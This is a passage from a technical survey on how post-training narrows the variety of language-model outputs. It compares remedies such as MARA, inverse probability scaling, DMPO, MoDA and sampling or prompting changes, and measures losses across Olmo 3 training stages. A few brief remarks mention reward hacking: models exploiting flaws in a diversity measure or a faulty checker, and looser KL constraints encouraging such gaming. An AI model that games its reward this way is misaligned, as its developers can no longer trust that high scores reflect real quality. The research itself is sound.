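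The theory doesn't fully explain this stability. If each token's probability were independent of the tokens before it, raising the global temperature would have the same effect as raising the sampling temperature. The policy's output probably stays readable because the loss only compares answers in the training data and gives no direct reward for gibberish. The main comparisons keep β at 0.1, so they don't separate the effect of splitting the penalty from the effect of using DPO with a larger β.

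More variety helped only on difficult mathematics problems. On the hard part of GSM8K, with 128 attempts per problem, the new method solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best, because concentrating on the most likely solution is a good strategy when that solution is usually right. The hard subset has only 200 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

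On multiple-choice questions, the DPO model was more overconfident than the model it started from. Raising α/β reversed this while keeping accuracy about the same. This result is useful, but the test measures the probabilities of single letters, so it gives little information about variety in longer answers.

### Raising the reward of answers the reference rarely gives

A larger entropy weight only weakens the reference's influence on equally good answers. MARA, the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, removes that influence altogether. By the ratio rule, two answers are equally likely under the optimum when

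$$r(x,y) - r(x,z) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

MARA therefore picks a good answer $z$ that the reference gives often, known as the anchor, and assigns every other good answer the reward that satisfies this condition:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the reference model produces a correct proof a thousandth as often as the standard one, the rarer proof receives an extra reward of 6.9β. At β = 0.001 this is only 0.007, but it is enough to make the two proofs equally likely in the ideal policy.

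Substituting the new reward into the objective gives a simple interpretation. For each good answer, the reward minus the KL term becomes

$$r(x,z) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The first two terms are the same for all good answers, so only the entropy term differs among them. MARA therefore keeps the reference model only for poor answers.

This has a drawback when some good answers are better than others. In the running example, A and B have a reward of 1 and C has 1.5, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Making all three equally likely at β = 0.1, with A as the anchor, means changing B's reward to 1.07 and C's to 1.18, which removes C's advantage over the other two. A developer has to set a threshold for "good", and training no longer favours the best answer among those above it.

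Because MARA gives every good answer the same probability, it favours ideas that can be phrased in many ways. If one proof has 1,000 correct phrasings and another has ten, the policy gives the first proof 99% of the time. MARA also loses some of the reference model's protection against reward errors. If an automatic check wrongly accepts a strange answer, an ordinary KL penalty keeps that answer rare relative to the correct ones, while MARA makes it equally probable.

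GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language-model tasks with and without automatic checks, and on a model that designs molecules. They report that it increased variety, with equal or better quality, under both forward and reverse KL penalties, in cases where neither penalty worked alone. MARA doesn't need a separate measure of how much answers differ, so a model trained with it can't raise its score by exploiting flaws in one.

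### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* compensates for how often the current policy gives an answer, rather than how often the reference does. Its analysis uses a simplified policy that has one adjustable score $z_i$ for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$ by exponentiating and rescaling. Training on the mean reward $\bar r$ then changes each score at the rate

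$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Suppose two correct outcomes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.1. The mean reward is 0.9, so the scores of the correct outcomes rise at rates of 0.06 and 0.03. The gap between their scores grows in favour of the more common outcome, although it is no better. The paper describes this growth as exponential, but the difference between a correct outcome's reward and the mean, $r_i - \bar r$, shrinks as wrong outcomes disappear, so the drift slows, and there is none when all outcomes earn the same reward.

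Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the factor $p_i$. The new rate and its resting point are

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k, \qquad p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

The two correct outcomes each end up with a probability of one half. In practice, the algorithm estimates probabilities from the group of answers that GRPO samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach one correct outcome and the other four reach another, each of the 12 gets a reward of 1.33 and each of the four gets 4, so both outcomes receive the same total. A limit on the scaling prevents very rare outcomes from receiving extreme rewards.

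Making probability proportional to reward is risky when there are many poor answers with rewards just above zero. If a thousand answers each had a reward of 0.1 and one had a reward of 1, the poor answers would together receive 99% of the probability. Adding the same amount to every reward also changes the distribution that training converges to. Preference pairs can't determine that amount because they only show differences between rewards, so the method suits automatic checks that give wrong answers a reward of exactly zero.

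The method also needs outcomes that repeat. If all 16 samples are different stories, each has a frequency of 1/16, every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation removes the change. Open-ended writing would need an extra step to group similar answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu add in their conference slides for *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL* that the method works with GRPO and REINFORCE but can't replace PPO, which uses a separate network to predict rewards.

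The clearest test was a grid on which several regions have equally high rewards. In two dimensions, GRPO settled on one region, while the scaled version found all of them. The scaled version's distance from the target distribution was about a ninth of GRPO's in two dimensions, but about 70% of GRPO's in four. The target was defined as proportional to reward, so the test favours a method designed to reach that distribution. The paper also reports less collapse, with equal or better performance, when a language model lists hypotheses and when a chemical model designs molecules.

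### Matching a target within a group of answers

*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds an explicit target to GRPO. Its method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and computes two distributions over them. The target $p$ depends on the rewards, and the policy's distribution $q$ depends on the average log-probability per token:

$$p_i \propto e^{r_i/T}, \qquad q_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

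Here $T$ is a temperature and $G$ is the size of the group. The paper presents the added term as an approximation to forward KL. The term uses squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when the policy's probability of giving a particular answer is close to zero.

The paper claims that a perfect match makes the policy's probabilities proportional to $e^{r/T}$. This doesn't follow, because $q$ uses the average log-probability per token. Suppose two correct solutions of 400 and 500 tokens both average −0.3. They count as equally likely in $q$, but the policy is about ten trillion times as likely to generate the shorter one. The target also covers only answers that the current policy has just produced. Like a penalty on the policy's own samples, it can protect a kind of solution that still appears, but can't restore one that has disappeared.

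DMPO's main results measure the quality of solutions, not how many different ones the final model gives. On combinatorial problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality against GRPO's 40.1% when the problems were in text, and 43.1% against 38.4% when they were in images. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0%. The gains are consistent with the policy having explored more, since combinatorial problems have many valid solutions but few excellent ones.

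*SAGE* (2026) argues that weakening the constraint to stay close to the reference model, including by switching to a forward KL, can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable, encourages reward hacking or lowers pass@1. DMPO avoids some of this risk because it keeps GRPO's ordinary KL penalty.

### Keeping several successful strategies in an agent

Variety can give a model that acts in several steps, such as an online shopping agent, another way to finish a task when one route fails. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that always buys a laptop charger through the brand's page. If that page stops working, the agent can't finish the task.

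The method starts with a successful attempt, returns to a point in the middle of it and asks a stronger model for different actions. The stronger model then plays out each alternative to see whether it succeeds. This produces several labelled branches from the same situation.

A target then sets the odds between successful branches. It raises the reference's probabilities to a power $c$ between 0 and 1 and rescales them:

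$$q(j) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)^{c}$$

With the default $c = 0.5$, two successful branches with probabilities of 90% and 10% under the reference get targets of 75% and 25%. At $c = 0$ the targets would be equal, and at $c = 1$ they would keep the reference's odds. For two successful branches, the loss is lowest when the policy's odds match this target. For a successful branch and a failed one, it is the ordinary DPO loss. The method therefore uses preferences to separate success from failure, without having to label one of two successful branches as worse.

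Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B using branches from a 122-billion-parameter model. They tested it on two simple game worlds, BabyAI and BabaIsAI, and on a simulated online shop. To measure variety, they grouped successful attempts that differed only superficially and divided the number of groups by the number of valid attempts. Incoherent behaviour can't raise this score, because failures don't count as strategies. Their method had the highest success rate and the highest variety of the training methods they compared, including two versions of DivPO that used the same branches. Agents trained with it also recovered most often after the researchers replaced one of their actions.

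The branches account for much of the gain in success. Using them instead of separately sampled attempts raised the success rate of Ko and colleagues' method by 5 points on BabyAI and 16 on BabaIsAI, and that of ordinary DPO by 8 and 16. Without the branches, 79% of the comparisons came from the first fifth of an attempt, so training had little information about later decisions. Branching requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a game but often impossible on a live website.

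### One model with several numbered roles

All these methods build variety into the policy's ordinary behaviour, even for questions with one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes variety optional. Its method, MoDA, trains one model to answer each prompt under six instructions that differ only in a number, such as "You are role 3". Users can sample from several roles when they want different ideas, or leave the instruction out when they want a single answer.

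Training uses GRPO with a reward for quality and a reward for difference. An answer's difference reward depends on its nearest neighbour among the six:

$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. If five roles give the same answer and one gives another, the five get nothing and the outlier gets the reward. An alternative from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, uses a determinant, which measures the volume that the answers' embeddings span. That reward is close to zero as soon as any two answers are nearly identical. *Forty Shades of Blue* criticises it for giving the whole group the same reward, so that training can't tell which answer added the variety.

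A quality gate withholds the difference reward from poor answers. MoDA scores five answers from the original model and sets the threshold at

$$\tau = s_{\min} + k\,(s_{\max} - s_{\text{mean}})$$

where $k$ is a fraction. If the lowest, mean and highest scores are 2, 5 and 7, the threshold is at most 4, which is below the original model's average. The gate therefore keeps out clearly bad answers but doesn't ensure that varied answers are as good as ordinary ones. A separate quality reward pushes scores further up, and penalties discourage excessive length, switching to another language and mentioning the role.

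After MoDA training, Qwen3-8B gave 40 different answers in 100 attempts at "Name a shade of blue", compared with about 18 before. On a set of creative and scientific tasks, its average embedding distance was 156% higher than the original model's. The distance was 0.482 with MoDA and 0.274 with the strongest DivPO baseline, and a version of the Vendi score was 4.4 with MoDA and 2.86 with DivPO. MoDA's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 10.3 points higher than the original model's and 7.0 points higher than DivPO's.

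MoDA rewards distance between sentence embeddings, and the main measure of variety also uses sentence embeddings, so the measured gain is partly a gain on the training objective. The count of blue shades is more convincing because it doesn't depend on embeddings. The general benchmarks mostly have one correct answer per question, so they show that the model has kept its ordinary skills, but not that its more unusual stories or research ideas are good.

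### What the measures of variety leave out

Embedding distance can reward a model for producing incoherent text, because two strings of unrelated words are far apart in an embedding even though a reader would hardly call them two ideas. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, embedding distance kept rising with temperature up to the highest settings, but a language model that judged how much the answers differed in content gave lower scores at those settings. Embedding distance is therefore much stronger evidence of variety when combined with a check that the answers are usable, such as MoDA's quality gate or the success requirement used for agents.

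Answer length biases measures of variety. A count of distinct words favours long answers because they have room for more words, while dividing that count by the total number of words favours short answers because long texts repeat common words. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) addresses this by choosing preference pairs that balance variety, quality and length. Training on only 3,000 such pairs raised variety in both wording and meaning on four creative tasks, and quality either rose or fell slightly.

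A model can also vary its words and topics and still tell the same kind of story. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories begin and how their emotional tone develops, which the usual measures of variety miss. Both became more uniform even under training methods designed to preserve variety. The paper tentatively attributes this to a slight bias in the preference data towards certain openings and emotional arcs, which training amplifies. Rewarding distance between embeddings would not necessarily correct such a bias, because two stories about different people in different places can have distant embeddings even if both open with the weather and end hopefully.

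The experiments so far also do not show whether the gains carry over to large models. Ko and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the main results for Soft Preference Learning, DivPO, deviation-weighted DPO and MoDA come from models with 7 or 8 billion. *Diverse, not Short* used models with up to 13 billion. It found that a 7-billion-parameter model could supply useful training pairs for the larger one, so generating varied data for a bigger model may take relatively little computation.

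## Measurements on finished models: where variety is lost and whether sampling restores it

A finished chat model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and any of these stages could have made its answers less varied. To find out which did, researchers need copies of the model saved after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, traces the loss using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish such copies.

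### Three lines of training from one base model

The measurements cover the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 12 versions trained from it. The three "Think" versions reason step by step before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The three "Instruct" versions answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

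Each version generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. The team removed any reasoning and measured the mean embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
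| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models, though wording often became more varied. In the Think model's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

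The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Algebra | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |
| Predicting a program's output | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

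DPO's large average effect on variety in the Instruct line comes mostly from summaries, mathematics and code. On stories and contested questions, where variety arguably matters most, both lines lost far more variety at SFT than at DPO. The loss came with a large gain in quality. A language-model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

### Why the training data are only a likely cause

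Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines where variety disappears. Their comparison shows no more than an association, because the two lines differ in more than the breadth of their SFT data. Just one of them reasons before answering, they used different DPO pairs, and each was trained only once.

The Instruct line also began its SFT from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, the second of which raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This suggests that broader data can restore some variety, but a new answer format, or retraining on any sufficiently different data, might have had a similar effect. A stronger test would train several models from the same starting point and change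 only the number of sources.

The order of the stages also matters, because a later stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line. Both lines ended with roughly a third of the base model's variety, so the Think line may already have been close to a minimum before DPO.

The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, yet average variety changed by only four or five points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a penalty can partly reverse the narrowing. These runs are weak evidence for that, because the Instruct line moved in the opposite direction and there was no matching run with a penalty. The RL-Zero models probably kept their variety partly because they changed so little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt,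 compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

Some loss of variety is harmless. If a model gives three different wrong answers and one right one, training that leaves only the right answer reduces variety without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones alone ($D_c$). The part of the loss that consists of narrowing among correct answers is then

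$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

The table applies this to their published scores for the final Instruct model.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
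| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary gives similar shares except for MBPP, where it gives 38% but the published scores for both final models imply more than 60%.

So on HumanEval nearly all the lost variety was among wrong answers, but on the other tasks most of it was not. The HumanEval figure is uncertain, because the correct-answer score needs at least two correct answers to a problem and the base model solved at most 23 of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts. More generally, the base model's correct answers come from easier problems than the trained models', so $D_c$ doesn't compare the models on quite the same problems.

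When a model's correct answers become less varied, a user gains less from taking the most common of 16 answers. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Much of that difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. Two models that each solved about 49% of the algebra problems give a fairer comparison. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for the Think model with its reasoning switched off, whose correct answers were half as varied.

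### Which stage other studies blame

Researchers suspected early on that preference training reduces variety. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. They found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) recount in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. According to Karouzos and colleagues, later studies attributed the loss to DPO in narrative writing, to training on rewards in creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning.

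*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes part of the loss to the preference labels. Annotators tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias, and Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that this holds even between equally correct answers. A simple model of the bias adds $a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to each answer's true reward, where $a$ is the strength of the bias. The formula for the ideal policy then becomes

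$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + a/\beta}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training exaggerates the reference model's existing leanings, as it does when the reference already matches people's preferences. Even perfect training on unlimited labels would therefore reduce variety among equally good answers.

Reinforcement learning can further reduce the variety of a model's solutions on the tasks it targets. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, variety fell in 14 of the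 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training, that number was as low as 22, depending on the algorithm.

This is consistent with the small average changes in Olmo 3, because reinforcement learning did not target most of the 15 tasks there. On GSM8K, which resembles the training problems, reinforcement learning removed 37 points of the Instruct line's variety.

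SFT, DPO and RLHF can each reduce a model's variety if the training data favour one side. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two options that express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, using SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. With each method, the favoured side became increasingly dominant, including on topics absent from the training data and in free-form answers. The experiment exaggerates ordinary training because nearly all its labels favour one side by design, but it shows that neither preference training nor SFT is solely responsible for the loss of variety.

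### Models that are too varied

Less variety is a fault only relative to some target. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with the people they are supposed to imitate. For each prompt they compute the chance that two independent answers coincide, and divide the model's figure by the human one:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.5. If one fine-tuned model gives the answers 80% and 20% of the time and another gives them 20% and 80% of the time, the average of the two models is right, but two samples from either model agree with probability 0.68, a ratio of 1.36. Random errors from limited data therefore push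 models towards too little variety, while a starting model that spreads its answers more widely than people do has the opposite effect.

Fine-tuning on enough human data removes both errors. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$\big|C(\text{people}) - C(\text{model})\big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

and SFT on human answers reduces the divergence on the right. At 0.01 nats, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1.

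The tests used four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three opinion surveys, three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. After about 3,000 training examples, all four stayed within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to the human level, rose to 2.22 on a US survey before it recovered.

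For programming problems, the comparison measured how similar two programs' structures are instead of counting exact matches. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, with one ratio as low as 0.74, and both Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models' ratios towards 1. So SFT doesn't inherently reduce variety, and its effect depends on the starting model and what it learns to imitate. The evidence that the Qwen models were too varied is less certain, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may have come from incorrect programs.

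### Sameness across different models

Switching to a second chatbot may not produce a new idea either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended prompts based on real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. Within a single model, the average embedding similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. The study doesn't establish a cause, but shared pretraining data, synthetic data from other models and similar preference training could all contribute.

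Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. A stricter baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

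Variety also looks low when ideas are counted directly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers showing how often they would make it today.

### Changing the temperature

The simplest remedy that needs no retraining is a higher sampling temperature $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token:

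$$p_i^{(T)} \propto p_i^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 makes rare tokens more likely, whether they are good or bad. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 97%, a good alternative has 2%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally.

| Setting | Most likely token | Good alternative | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ = 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| $T$ = 1.5 | 48% | 4% | 49% |
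| $T$ = 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| $T$ = 2, then min-p = 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0% |

In this invented case, raising the temperature alone ruins the text long before the good alternative becomes common. Min-p sampling avoids this by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, here a tenth. But because it filters by probability alone, it would also have discarded a good alternative that started at 0.5%.

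The gains from raising the temperature are uneven. d'Aliberti and colleagues report that a higher temperature can reveal more correct solutions but sometimes lowers accuracy. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models had to name unrelated words at temperatures from 0.9 to 1.2. On average, a quarter of each model's output still consisted of its ten most frequent words, and "xylophone" was among the most frequent in all three model families.

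The evidence for min-p is weaker than its popularity suggests. Jiang and colleagues combined min-p = 0.1 with a temperature of 2, and 61% of the similarities still exceeded 0.8, compared with 79% at a temperature of 1 without min-p. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the paper describes the first as a share of answer pairs and the second as a share of averages. The higher temperature may also explain some of the drop. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the trade-off between them.

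### Changing the request

Verbalized Sampling, a method from 2025, changes the prompt instead. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and software then picks one joke according to the stated probabilities. Because the model writes the jokes in one reply, it can avoid repeating itself. Leaving the random choice to software also avoids a problem described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), in which a model may be able to describe the mixture of answers it should give but still fail to produce it. One of the paper's test prompts states that the model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

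Asking a model to state a probability for each answer, as Verbalized Sampling does, may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on questions with many right answers, requesting up to 100 answers at a time. GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when the prompt asked for all of them, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

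*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) randomised how the prompt presented each logic puzzle and measured how widely the answers spread over the possible solutions. On one task, randomising increased this spread in three models by 23 to 25 points more than Verbalized Sampling did, and by 27 to 34 points more than a higher temperature did. The temperature baseline was a strong one, since it used min-p and the highest setting that kept the answers valid.

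Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompt for metaphors, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In their strongest variants, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be assigned to an idea. But the share of answers that fitted no clear idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They didn't test the quality of the new metaphors.

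Other methods add randomness where it does less harm to the text. In *Gacha Decoding* (2026), the model first samples a short plan at temperature 1.2, then writes the full answer at its normal temperature. Reasoning in different languages has a similar purpose. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), mixing languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

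### Drawing on the base model

If the base model is more varied and the finished model is better, a system can combine them while generating each token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) proposes a decoding method of this kind. One simple way to combine them is to take a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. For whole answers, with the base model as the reference and a weight $w$ on it, the formula for the ideal policy gives

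$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,w}\, (\pi^*)^{1-w} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(1-w)\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the ideal policy for a tighter constraint, with β replaced by $\beta/(1-w)$, so the developer can in effect raise β after training. In the example with answers A, B and C, training at β = 0.1 leaves A and B with a combined probability of 5.7%. Giving the base model half the weight raises that probability to 42%.

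Blending the base model with the finished model brings back the base model's faults along with its variety, and the system has to run both models for every token. The decoder also combines them one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole answers. If the two models give high probability to different continuations, the blend may produce a sentence that neither would have written.

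Changing the finished model's activations or weights requires no second model, but the reported gains are small. In *CreativityNeuro*, adding a fixed vector to the activations reduced repetition by 6.6% in sentence-length answers and 3.0% in paragraphs. The paper's own method, which edits the weights, reduced it by 2.4% and 5.5%.

### Can generation settings recover what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time can't fix the loss of variety on their own. In their main test, they switched off the Think models' reasoning and report that this didn't restore variety, but their published scores for summaries contradict that result.

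| Summaries by the final Think model | Embedding distance | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 → 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.091 → 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| XSum | 0.092 → 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

Variety rose substantially and quality fell, so at least part of the gain in variety probably came from bad summaries. The result is consistent with a trade-off between the two, but it doesn't rule out better settings. The temperature comparison covered only the base model, not the finished models that had lost variety. On the base model, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, with a stricter cut-off for unlikely tokens, increased the embedding distance by 14%.

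Attempts to recover missing solutions by taking many samples support their conclusion better. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Python problems had several hundred known solutions on average, and the model found between one and four. More samples help little when the model very rarely produces the missing solutions. If a solution has a probability of one in 100,000, 512 attempts miss it 99.5% of the time. Combining answers from two models covered more solutions than either model alone, because the models produced different ones.

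Unlike drawing more samples, a new prompt changes the model's probabilities, so asking for a list, a different presentation or a particular point of view may make a rare answer common. This works only as long as the model can still follow the request, and Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training eventually damages that ability. Their models at first answered from either side when instructed to, but as training continued they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the prompt asked for. For a given number of steps, the damage was greater when the constraint keeping the model close to its starting point was weaker, under both RLHF and DPO.

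The models usually failed because they could no longer recognise which of the two answers expressed the requested view. They rarely refused the instruction. The ability to express a requested view lasted longer in free-form writing, where some models could still argue for a view whose multiple-choice option they no longer picked. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise the two views. This restored much of their ability to follow instructions from either side and left their default answers mostly unchanged.
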